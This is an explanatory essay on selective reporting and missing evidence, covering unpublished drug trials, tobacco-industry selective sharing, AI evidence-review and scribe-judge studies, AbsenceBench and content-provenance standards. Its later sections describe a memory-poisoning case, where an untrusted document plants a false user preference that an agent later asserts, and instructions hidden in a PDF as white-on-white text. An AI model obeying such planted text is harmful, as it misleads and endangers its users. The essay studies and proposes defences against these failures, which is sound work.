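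A registry, unlike an article, can show readers that a study exists even when its result hasn't appeared. Buyers in the disclosure games needed a sign of this kind before they could infer anything from a seller's silence, and the placeholders in AbsenceBench gave language models a similar sign. A registry entry also lists the planned outcomes, so anyone can compare them with the ones in the article.

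*Intranasal administration of stem cells and their derivatives*, a review of treatments given through the nose, shows how much a trial registry can reveal. Of the 19 records in the review, 11 existed only as registry entries. One was a placebo-controlled trial with 18 participants that ended in January 2023 and had posted no results more than two years later. Without the registry, the reviewers might never have heard of this trial. But they still don't know whether the treatment worked, and the missing results could mean a bad outcome or a slow researcher.

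In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. In October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026). Enforcement had been weak for years. Turner and colleagues report in their follow-up that the government had by then left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

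Other trials never enter the registry. The reporting law exempts Phase 1 trials, which are the earliest tests in people. Many older trials took place before the registry existed. Some journals that officially require registration still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all. The follow-up lists no public registry number for any of the six unpublished trials of newer antidepressants, including the five on vilazodone. Its researchers knew about those trials from the FDA's files.

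A more thorough remedy is for journals to accept or reject a study before anyone knows the result, judging it on its question and methods. By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered this option, known as Registered Reports, but few major medical journals did.

### How the tobacco industry used real studies

The missing evidence on antidepressants was in the FDA's files. The tobacco industry showed that it is possible to mislead people even when all the evidence is published.

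In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article on cigarettes and cancer. Six months later, doctors showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. Six US tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, and in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a well-known geneticist. The committee mainly found, funded and promoted research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) retells this history, drawing on work by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

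The tobacco industry publicised independent research that suited it, a practice Weatherall and colleagues call selective sharing. In 1954 its research committee sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The industry also practised biased production, paying for research and publishing the results only if they helped.

The tobacco industry could even make use of excellent science. Its research body supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work had obvious value for public health, but it also gave the industry another cause of lung cancer to talk about.

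A funder can go further and look for scientists whose usual methods tend to produce the answer it wants. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of a class of heart drugs. Industry paid for studies that measured irregular heartbeats, which found that the drugs reduced them. Later studies counted deaths and showed that the drugs substantially increased them.

*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the committee's successor and two other industry research bodies, and that a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating them. The companies still fund research. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites an analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. Those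 figures alone don't show whether the companies withheld bad results or chose questions less likely to reveal harm.

### A model of the propagandist

The tobacco campaign's effect is hard to judge from history because smoking was popular and the companies also gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model of the campaign.

In the model, scientists compare two options. Option A is known to succeed half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A and learn nothing new. All the scientists then update their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. The run ends when all are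 more than 99% confident that B is better or all have settled on A.

Policymakers run no tests themselves. They start out sceptical of B and hear directly from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did badly. He does not invent results or influence the scientists. Even so, in many runs the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

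To see why, suppose B succeeds 55% of the time and twenty scientists each test it ten times per round. For someone who thinks the true rate is either 55% or 45%, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. The change in the odds therefore depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures.

An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so it favours the truth by one net success. But about 26% of studies have more failures than successes by chance, and in these, failures outnumber successes by about three on average. With twenty scientists, the propagandist gets about five such studies a round, with roughly 16 net failures in total. A policymaker who hears directly from ten scientists gets only ten net successes to offset them, so she drifts towards the wrong answer. She would have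 to hear from at least 16 of the twenty for the successes to balance the failures.

Small studies help the propagandist a great deal because they are more likely to point the wrong way. If each scientist tested B a hundred times per round, only about 13% of studies would point the wrong way, and with a thousand tests fewer than one in a thousand would. A large difference between the options also leaves him fewer misleading studies to use. If B succeeded 70% of the time, only about 5% of the ten-test studies would point the wrong way.

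Adding scientists can make policymakers more likely to be misled. If policymakers have time to listen to only a few scientists, the extra ones mostly give the propagandist more results that point the wrong way by chance. A long scientific debate also helps him when he is already winning, because he has more time to share those results.

In another version of the model by Weatherall and colleagues, the propagandist ran his own honest experiments and published only those that went against B. He did best by splitting his data into the smallest possible studies. A single study of a thousand tests would almost certainly show that B is better, leaving him nothing to publish, but if he ran the same tests as a thousand separate studies, he could publish the 450 or so failures and B would appear never to work. Adding scientists always helped the policymakers in this version, because he could no longer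 use the scientists' unlucky results. Sharing other people's results was often more effective than running his own studies, and it is also cheaper and harder to detect.

Selection can mislead even without bad intentions. When a journalist who reported one result for each side every round replaced the propagandist, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. Their beliefs were never more accurate than under random selection.

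The model's biggest simplification is that policymakers take the propagandist's results at face value. They also count a study twice if they hear about it from both him and the scientist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but did not change the overall pattern. A policymaker who knew his selection rule could do much better. Weatherall and colleagues suggest adjusting for slanted sources as a possible defence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting sources can leave a community permanently divided. The model shows that the strategy can work under plausible conditions, which makes the historical case more convincing, but it can't measure how many years the campaign delayed regulation.

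Registration would have done little about selective sharing, since the inconvenient studies were already public. Reading as many of the studies as possible is better protection, and a computer should be able to do this more easily than a politician.

### AI systems that review evidence

It is uncertain whether AI systems use that advantage, and there is little published research on whether they look for unpublished trials. Human reviewers don't set a very high standard, since *How comprehensive is comprehensive?* reports that only about two-fifths of systematic reviews actively look for study reports outside journals.

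In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI systems will amplify publication bias. Chauhan puts the share of hypotheses presented as successful in the psychology literature at 92% and the share that hold up at 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The essay then multiplies together assumed biases in how AI systems retrieve, summarise and evaluate studies, and gets an amplification of 2.18 times. Chauhan says these are rough estimates, not measurements of a working system, so the figure shouldn't carry much weight.

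A search for evidence that a drug relieves depression tends to match abstracts that contain that claim. It may miss a report of a failed trial if the report uses different words. Better search could help find such reports, but it can't retrieve results that nobody made available.

AI search tools have also missed much of the published research. In the four case studies in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, the AI research assistant Elicit found between 24% and 67% of the studies included in the reviews. Those results date from 2025, and current tools may well do better.

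A larger test compares AI systems' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, which many doctors treat as the gold standard. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 9,000 questions from these reviews and blocked the systems from looking up the answers. The best of eight systems scored 0.337 out of 1 on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage. The systems could search the web, open pages and search papers, but had no dedicated tool for trial registries. They could have reached a registry through the web, but the score doesn't show whether they tried.

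Some newer systems do check for publication bias. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes one that uses funnel plots, which chart each study's effect against its precision. Results from small studies vary more, so without bias the points should form a roughly symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side has fewer points. A related method, trim-and-fill, estimates the missing studies and adjusts the average. These checks can suggest bias, but in 2008 Turner and colleagues wrote that no known test could reliably detect or rule out selective reporting.

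Reading the plots is also difficult. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI for Meta‐Analysis*, showed simulated funnel plots to GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 Vision, both now well out of date. They counted an answer only if the model gave it five times out of five. Under that rule, GPT-4o detected the bias in 40% of the biased cases and Llama in 53%. Xing and colleagues note that human researchers judging the plots by eye do no better than chance.

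*MetaRigor* (2026) describes a system that handles gaps more directly by keeping the results reviewers planned to analyse separate from those each study reported, so a missing result can stay visible as missing. This should help when an article leaves out an outcome, provided the system has found the study.

Finding a careful review may not be enough either. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), AI agents built on open-weight models tended to word a Cochrane review's conclusions too strongly even when they had access to the review. A reviewer's warning about missing trials could easily be lost that way.

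Vilazodone would be a hard case for any of these systems. Two published trials are far too few for a funnel plot, and the five missing trials have no listed registry number. To find them, an AI system would have to open the FDA's reviews of the drug on the agency's website.

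## Accurate medical records with something left out

Hospital records can mislead an AI system even when nobody stands to gain from what is left out, as the drug and tobacco companies did. The best-known example is a model that learned that asthma protects people with pneumonia.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients, which is cheaper and safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that the most accurate models were neural networks, whose reasoning people couldn't inspect. The project also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

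Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for pneumonia patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and sought help sooner.

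The figures below are invented to show how this can happen. Suppose doctors send 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, but only 10% of those without it, and choose at random within each group.

| Invented figures | Death rate with ordinary care | Death rate with intensive care | Share sent to intensive care | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |
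| No asthma | 10% | 3% | 10% | 9.3% |

With the same care, asthma patients die more often than other patients, but their overall death rate is lower because nearly all of them got the better care. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A model trained on data showing who had asthma and who died, but not who got which care, will learn that asthma patients are at lower risk of dying. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, an asthma patient with a predicted risk of 6.5% would face an actual risk of 20%.

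The real dataset also left out treatment. Its 46 features for each patient came from the medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. Adding treatment would have helped only if some asthma patients had received ordinary care. If all of them had gone to intensive care, even a complete record couldn't have shown what happens to those who don't. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to find out is usually unethical.

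### How the doctors caught it

No integrity check could have found this error, because the records correctly showed that the patients had asthma and that most of them survived. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed it too, because researchers usually test a model on patients held back from the same dataset, where asthma patients also do well. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer, readable type of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It learned the same asthma pattern and was slightly more accurate than the four other methods they tried.

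The researchers caught the error because they could read the rule in one program, and doctors knew from outside the data that acting on it couldn't be safe. The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they had no way of knowing what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home.

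The project therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The resulting model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change it.

The newer model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs investigating. Being able to read a model helps only if the reader knows enough about the subject to find such a pattern surprising. In a less familiar field, readers could easily mistake a pattern like the asthma rule for a discovery.

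### When a missing test is a clue

In the pneumonia records, most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, because the dataset used 0 for tests that nobody had done or whose results were assumed normal. The newer model rated these patients as lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. Similarly, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever prepared the data had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

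Researchers call missing data informative when the gaps help predict the outcome, even for someone who already knows all the recorded results. In symbols:

P(outcome | results, which tests were done) ≠ P(outcome | results)

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a lactate test. The order is a sign that the patient looked ill, whatever the result. The doctor's choice of tests is a selection rule, like the coin reporter's choice of flips, and a reader who knows the rule can learn from which tests are missing.

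In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) tested whether language models do this. They gave models the laboratory results from the first 48 hours of 500 emergency admissions to a coronary care unit and asked for each patient's risk of dying. Their main tests used four sizes of Qwen-3, a family of openly available models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

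The prompt came in four versions. One did not mention missing tests, and another listed them as "Not measured". A third added an instruction to consider why they were missing. The last included the explanation that doctors had skipped these tests because they thought the patient was stable.

The results below are log-losses, where lower is better. For each patient, the log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.69.

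| Model size | Missing tests left out | Listed as "Not measured" | Asked why they were missing | Told what they meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 14 billion | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Listing the missing tests made little difference, and asking the models why the tests were missing made the two largest models worse. Telling the models what the gaps meant was the only approach that clearly helped at every model size. The gaps did contain useful information. When a logistic regression trained on about 2,700 patients was also given which tests were missing, its log-loss fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

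Some of the models' improvement may have come from lowering their risk estimates for all patients, since the instruction was to treat missing tests as reassuring. But their predictions tended to improve for the same patients as the logistic regression's had, so the models probably did make some use of the pattern.

Kobayashi and colleagues also showed the models earlier patients and their outcomes. With 50 examples and the explanation, the smallest model scored 0.39, the best result in the main tests, where lower is better. The 14-billion-parameter model's score worsened from 0.43 to 0.52. The examples could make models far too confident that patients with alarming results would die, when some of them survived.

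These models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may need less help. A harder problem is that the explanation is true only in some settings. If a patient types half of her blood results into a chatbot, the gaps depend on what she thought was worth typing, and Kobayashi and colleagues warn that mishandling them could endanger her. A model that treated those gaps as a sign that nothing was wrong could miss something serious.

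### Omissions in notes written by AI

An ambient scribe is an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Every sentence in the draft can be true even though the patient's drug allergy is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

A second model, called a judge, often checks the draft against a transcript of the consultation. To test how well judges notice omissions, the researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one error. In 298 of the copies a fact is missing, and in the other 202 something has been added or changed.

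Building the clean notes was hard. All 98 clinician-written notes that the researchers audited differed from their transcripts in some important way, with an average of 7 to 11 such discrepancies per note. So the researchers listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the notes to match. Removing a fact was also hard, because medical notes repeat information. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

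The researchers measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the clean version. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. They tried eight versions of a judge built on an OpenAI GPT model. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it judged each note once or eight times.

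The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even the best version, which the researchers had explicitly asked about missing information, did little better than guessing.

In real use, a judge sees only one note, with no clean copy to compare it against. Tested this way, the same version flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, which makes it nearly useless. Two of the versions showed the same imbalance when run on a Gemini model, although one of them caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The GPT judges had to answer without reasoning first, a setting the researchers chose to match the budgets of deployed systems. This probably understates how well the judges could perform.

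Rewording the prompt and polling the judge repeatedly helped only slightly. The researchers got a much larger improvement by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing. A version that did this in several steps caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A single prompt that gave the model room to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

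That still leaves almost two-thirds of the omissions undetected. Both methods also failed when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared in another. For instance, the examination section might omit an important finding that the doctor's conclusions still mention.

People may not share this weakness. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only about a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

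The imbalance also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers to questions and reliably spotted items that didn't belong. It also seemed to find missing items fairly often, but it proposed additions to complete lists at least as often, so its proposals were not evidence that anything was missing.

Newer models have similar trouble with pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images from which an essential part had been removed. On average, the models recognised that the part was not visible 50.6% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 46.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 54.2% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so 70.1% of the time. On 16% of the images, all nine models failed.

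### Finding gaps with the original at hand

The clinical judges had to work out which parts of a conversation belonged in a note. *AbsenceBench*, the June 2025 test of whether models notice deleted text, sets a much simpler task. The model gets an original document and a copy with about 10% of it removed, and has to list what is missing. The documents are poems of up to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub.

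The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the lines the model lists that are actually missing, and recall is the share of the missing lines that the model lists.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that copied the whole original would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, giving an F1 of about 18%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, averaged 69.6% when it could reason before answering. It scored 96.0% on numbers, 72.7% on poems and 40.0% on code. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did better overall, with 71.2%. Reasoning improved scores by 7.9% on average, but the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments), more than the average length of the task.

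The researchers also reversed the task by inserting lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code. The three models they tested found nearly all the inserted lines in the poems and scored at least 86.2% on code, so the models' difficulty was specific to omissions.

The researchers blame the attention mechanism, which matches against a "key" for each piece of text, because a deleted line has no key. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker in each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the model exactly where to look.

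Scores for newer models are hard to find. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rebuild the test from a description, but only to check whether it could reproduce one model's published results.

Nobody seems to have published results for models that can run their own code during the test. These models should do very well, because a simple program can compare two files line by line, as the researchers note.

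But that program needs both files. *AbsenceBench* always supplies the original, and the clinical judges always had the transcript. A system misled by selected documents has no complete version to compare them with. It is more like a doctor who inherits a patient's notes from another hospital, or a reader of the antidepressant literature who has never seen the FDA's files. A perfect score on *AbsenceBench* would therefore be weak evidence that a model can notice when it has received only part of the record.

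### Judging a record without the original

A reader who doesn't have the original can still ask what a record was supposed to cover. Suppose a patient's notes don't mention a penicillin allergy. If the notes include a full allergy history, the doctor has good reason to think the patient isn't allergic to penicillin, but if they cover only a visit for a sprained ankle, she should ask the patient.

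Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *When Absence Is Evidence*. The model has to answer "no" or "unknown" to a question about something that isn't in the material it receives. "No" is correct only if the material is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. A complete list of the conference's papers justifies "no" if the phrase appears in none of the titles. The top twenty search results don't, and neither does a complete list of main-track papers.

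The synthetic part of the test has 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in the description of what the material covers. A model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets exactly half of these examples right. Another 1,599 examples use real conference proceedings and drug labels. In the drug label examples, the material may be the whole warnings section, a single subsection, or just the highlights.

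Min and colleagues tested models from three families. The models often recognised a complete source even when it wasn't labelled as complete, but they were much worse at recognising an unlabelled partial source. They often answered "no" when the right answer was "unknown". The same weakness appeared with real documents, though its size varied between models and sources. Changing the prompt mostly traded one error for the other. Models that became more careful about partial lists also answered "unknown" more often when the list was complete.

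## Signed photographs and logged tool results: what a record of origin proves

One way to keep an item's context with it is to attach the context and sign the two together. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations have agreed on a standard for doing this with photographs, video and other media through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition calls its signed records Content Credentials. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony among the companies that steer the coalition.

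### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard. According to the C2PA technical specification, the camera writes statements about the picture, called assertions, which can include the camera's details and its GPS position. It also hashes the picture, which ties the assertions to that picture alone. It then lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim with a private key, and stores the whole package, called a manifest, inside the image file.

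The photographer then crops the picture in an editing program that also supports the standard. The program adds a second manifest, which records the crop and refers to the camera's manifest, and signs it with its own key. If she combines several pictures, the program records each one as an "ingredient" and notes whether its credentials were valid. It has to check them then because the finished file doesn't usually contain each full original, so nobody could recompute the hashes later.

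When a reader opens the picture, a program recomputes its hash, verifies the signature, and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer that C2PA trusts. It then shows the reader the picture's history.

The history can have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, nothing records the crop, and the next program's signature implicitly covers it. Since December 2025, C2PA has recommended that every list of edits be marked as complete or incomplete. People can also remove assertions on purpose, for example to hide the identity of a human rights worker who filmed police violence. The new claim must then record that something was removed, much like the placeholders that helped language models notice deleted lines.

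The whole manifest can disappear too, because many websites strip such data from the files they handle. IPTC describes the data as removable by design. A reader can sometimes find a stored copy of the manifest by using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from what the picture looks like.

C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". A camera can validly sign a photograph of a staged accident, and the signature gives no information about what the photographer left outside the frame.

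A publisher can add a second signature covering the caption, date and location. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose but doesn't judge whether what they publish is true. A signed caption is therefore testimony, like the manager's letter about the bookkeeper.

### The Glasgow fire

On 8 March 2026, eight days after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, a large fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. An account on X posted a video of the fire with a caption saying it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. When users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about the video, it answered that it showed "firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building", according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. It later changed its answer to a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024.

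Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok also insisted a real photograph of the fire was AI-generated. Full Fact matched the video to a clip the BBC had also used, and identified the street in the photograph.

Suppose the people who filmed and photographed the fire had used phones that attached credentials, including GPS positions. Anyone who opened the original files could have seen that they were recorded in Glasgow on 8 March, and that a camera had produced the photograph. This would have been strong evidence against all of Grok's errors.

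If the phones had not recorded their positions, however, the credentials would have been just as valid but consistent with either city. The false caption was in the text of a post, outside the signed file, so checking the file couldn't have flagged it.

A trusted time-stamp from an outside authority proves that a signed file existed by a certain moment. It can help expose old footage passed off as new, which was common on X during the war. But it can't refute Grok's claim that a new video was from 2024, because an old recording can also get a new time-stamp. To refute that claim, a reader has to trust the camera's own clock.

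Even a correct place and date don't establish the cause. If the video had shown an ordinary kitchen fire in Tel Aviv, captioned as missile damage, valid credentials would have confirmed the city and the day, and might well have made the false caption more convincing.

Grok has made the opposite error with photographs that had correct captions. In August 2025 the news agency AFP published a picture of a malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza City. Grok misidentified it as a picture of a child in Yemen in 2018, and a French lawmaker who had shared it was publicly accused of spreading disinformation. Al-Monitor (2025) reports a similar mistake about another photograph by the same photographer, after which internet users accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation. A caption signed by AFP would have let anyone confirm where and when AFP said it took the pictures. The signature would not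 have proved the caption true, though in this case there was little reason to doubt AFP.

An AI system that has a record of origin must also use it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) follows Grok's replies about a fake video of strikes on a Tel Aviv airport. After a user-written correction appeared under the post, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but still called the footage real in some other replies. In March 2026, X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer about a genuine video from Tehran based on such a correction, but Grok kept saying the video was filmed in California in 2017.

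### A guess that comes back as an observation

AI agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as databases and web searches, and they need records of origin for their inputs. The software around an agent typically logs each tool's output and passes it to the model. A signed log can prove that a tool returned exactly these words, but some tools are themselves language models, so the words may still be false.

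Suppose an AI purchasing agent suspects that a new supplier is unreliable. It calls a tool named "risk expert", which sends the question to a second model and returns "High risk". The software files this answer next to the supplier's payment history from the accounts database, and the agent tells its user that a risk assessment found the supplier to be high-risk. The agent's suspicion now looks like a finding, even though the tool call added no new information about the supplier.

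*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a system treats a weakly supported claim as an observation after it passes through an interface the system trusts. In the paper's account, a claim has support if a chain of acceptable inferences connects it to observations. A step strengthens that support only if it adds a new observation or an independently validated rule of inference.

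They divide tools into three classes. An observer tool, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the outside world. A computation tool transforms existing observations in a fixed way, for instance by sorting them. A generator tool, such as a language model, produces new statements. Only results from observer and computation tools can count as observations.

Romanchuk and Bondar then argue that "self-licensing", in which models help to authorise their own claims, is inevitable in any system that meets three assumptions:

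- The system treats the agent's statements and the tools' results as interchangeable.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It decides whether the agent may assert a claim outright, assert it conditionally or not assert it, and statements by language models can influence this decision.

In the proof, the agent's model makes a claim, and a tool passes the claim to a second model, which comments on it. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, including this comment. The second model's output therefore influences whether the agent may assert the first model's claim. The argument doesn't depend on how good the second model is, so Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that a better one wouldn't help. They extend the conclusion to the common practice of having one model grade another's work.

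"Inevitable" is a strong word for a result that depends on a design choice. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that their proof no longer applies if the software labels generators and keeps their output out of the observations. They believe most agent frameworks don't do this, and cite three examples, but they don't measure how common the problem is.

The conclusion that the support is circular also seems too strong, because a second model may have information that the first lacks. If the second model agrees with 80% of the first model's true claims and 40% of its false ones, its agreement doubles the odds that a claim is true, which raises a probability of 50% to 67%. If the two models make the same mistakes, so that the second agrees with 80% of the false claims too, its agreement leaves the probability at 50%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how differently the models were trained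 and what each has been given to read.

Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that a guess is still a guess, however well informed. They acknowledge that their view doesn't count the quality of a model's reasoning as support, whereas a reliability-based theory of justification could count a second opinion from a model with a good track record. Patients seek a second doctor's opinion for much the same reason, even though that opinion isn't an observation either.

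The labels are also imperfect, because the type of tool that delivered an item is only a rough guide to where the item came from. A query to a hospital database counts as an observer tool, but the database may contain notes that an AI scribe drafted. A web search can return pages that models wrote. The system therefore needs to know the origin of each item.

Filtering is an even bigger problem, because Romanchuk and Bondar class it as a computation whose results can count as observations. A filter that keeps only the drug trials with positive results adds no new claims and involves no guesswork, but this same selection rule made the antidepressants look better than they were.

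### Storing a claim and supporting it

When an agent keeps memories between sessions, a claim from an untrusted source can come to look trustworthy over weeks. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that reads an untrusted document that falsely says the agent's user likes to share data publicly. A language model later condenses the agent's notes into a profile of the user and includes the statement without its source. In a later session, the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

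To prevent this, He and Yu propose typed provenance. The system labels every stored item by its role, such as an observed event, a report by a named person, an interpretation or a model's guess, and links it to the items it depends on. Nothing that depends on a guess or an unverified web page can become an observation or an attributed report. A user's signed message can support the claim that the user said something, but it can't become a direct observation of what the message describes. Before the agent says anything about itself or its user, a separate program checks whether the stored items support it.

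The links also help establish whether two records are independent. The program traces each record to its original sources. It counts two records as independent only if both have recognised sources and they share none, so five summaries of one conversation count as one source.

This test depends on the links being right, since fake accounts posing as independent sources could pass if nothing records their common origin. Separate sources can also be one-sided. The published antidepressant trials were separate experiments, so they could have passed, even though publication had filtered them all in the same direction.

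When the agent looks something up, the answer can be "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", with flags for records that conflict, are out of date or have been withheld. The "withheld" flag means that the system holds relevant records which the user isn't allowed to see. This is a rare case of a system recording that its own answer is incomplete. The user may never find out, because He and Yu let the system give the same reply whether it is withholding a record or has none. Even confirming that a confidential record exists can reveal a secret.

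He and Yu tested a simplified version of typed provenance on 24 hand-written cases, 19 of which contained a statement that the agent shouldn't make without qualification. It stopped all 19 and let through the five legitimate statements. A simpler rule that checked only a tag naming each item's source let through 18 of the 19. They wrote both the cases and the rules, and no language model had to interpret ordinary sentences. The result shows that the program follows its rules, and they don't present it as a test of a working agent.

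Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, asks for a broader property called agent epistemic integrity. An agent has it if its working information stays coherent, open to inspection and correctable enough for the actions it takes. That information includes what the agent believes, what its tools have already done, and which goals it is still pursuing. Each stored belief should come with its source, date, the conditions under which it is valid, and anything that has replaced it.

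Shen argues for this extra information with the example of an agent whose memory contains the instruction "email the vendor after confirming approval." In one case the approval is still current, and in another somebody has since revoked it. If the memory doesn't record the difference, the model receives the same input in both cases and must act the same way. Shen concludes that it must act wrongly in at least one of them.

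That conclusion also assumes that no single action is safe in both histories. The agent could, for example, ask whether the approval still stands. Shen's argument works best when the agent can't check, or when checking everything would take so long that the agent would be useless. Even a full set of dates and sources won't help if the manager revoked the approval over the phone and nobody recorded the call.

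### The case for provenance

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, set a standard that software could more easily enforce. They define epistemic integrity by three conditions on every claim a system produces. People must be able to identify and audit the claim's sources and to reconstruct the reasoning from those sources to the claim. No unauthorised input may have influenced the claim, but the definition doesn't require completeness.

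They appeal to how science works. When a chemist reports that a compound blocks a protein at a certain dose, the claim means something because others can trace who did the experiments, which instruments they used, and how they analysed the data. Nobody asks the chemist to prove that she has considered all the evidence.

If an agent reads papers, delegates work to other agents and writes up a conclusion, a reader may be unable to tell whether the conclusion came from the papers, the model's training, fabrication, or instructions that an attacker hid in a PDF as white-on-white text. Bhattarai and Vu also describe "provenance laundering", in which speculation in one document is presented as fact in a summary and then used as a premise in a recommendation.

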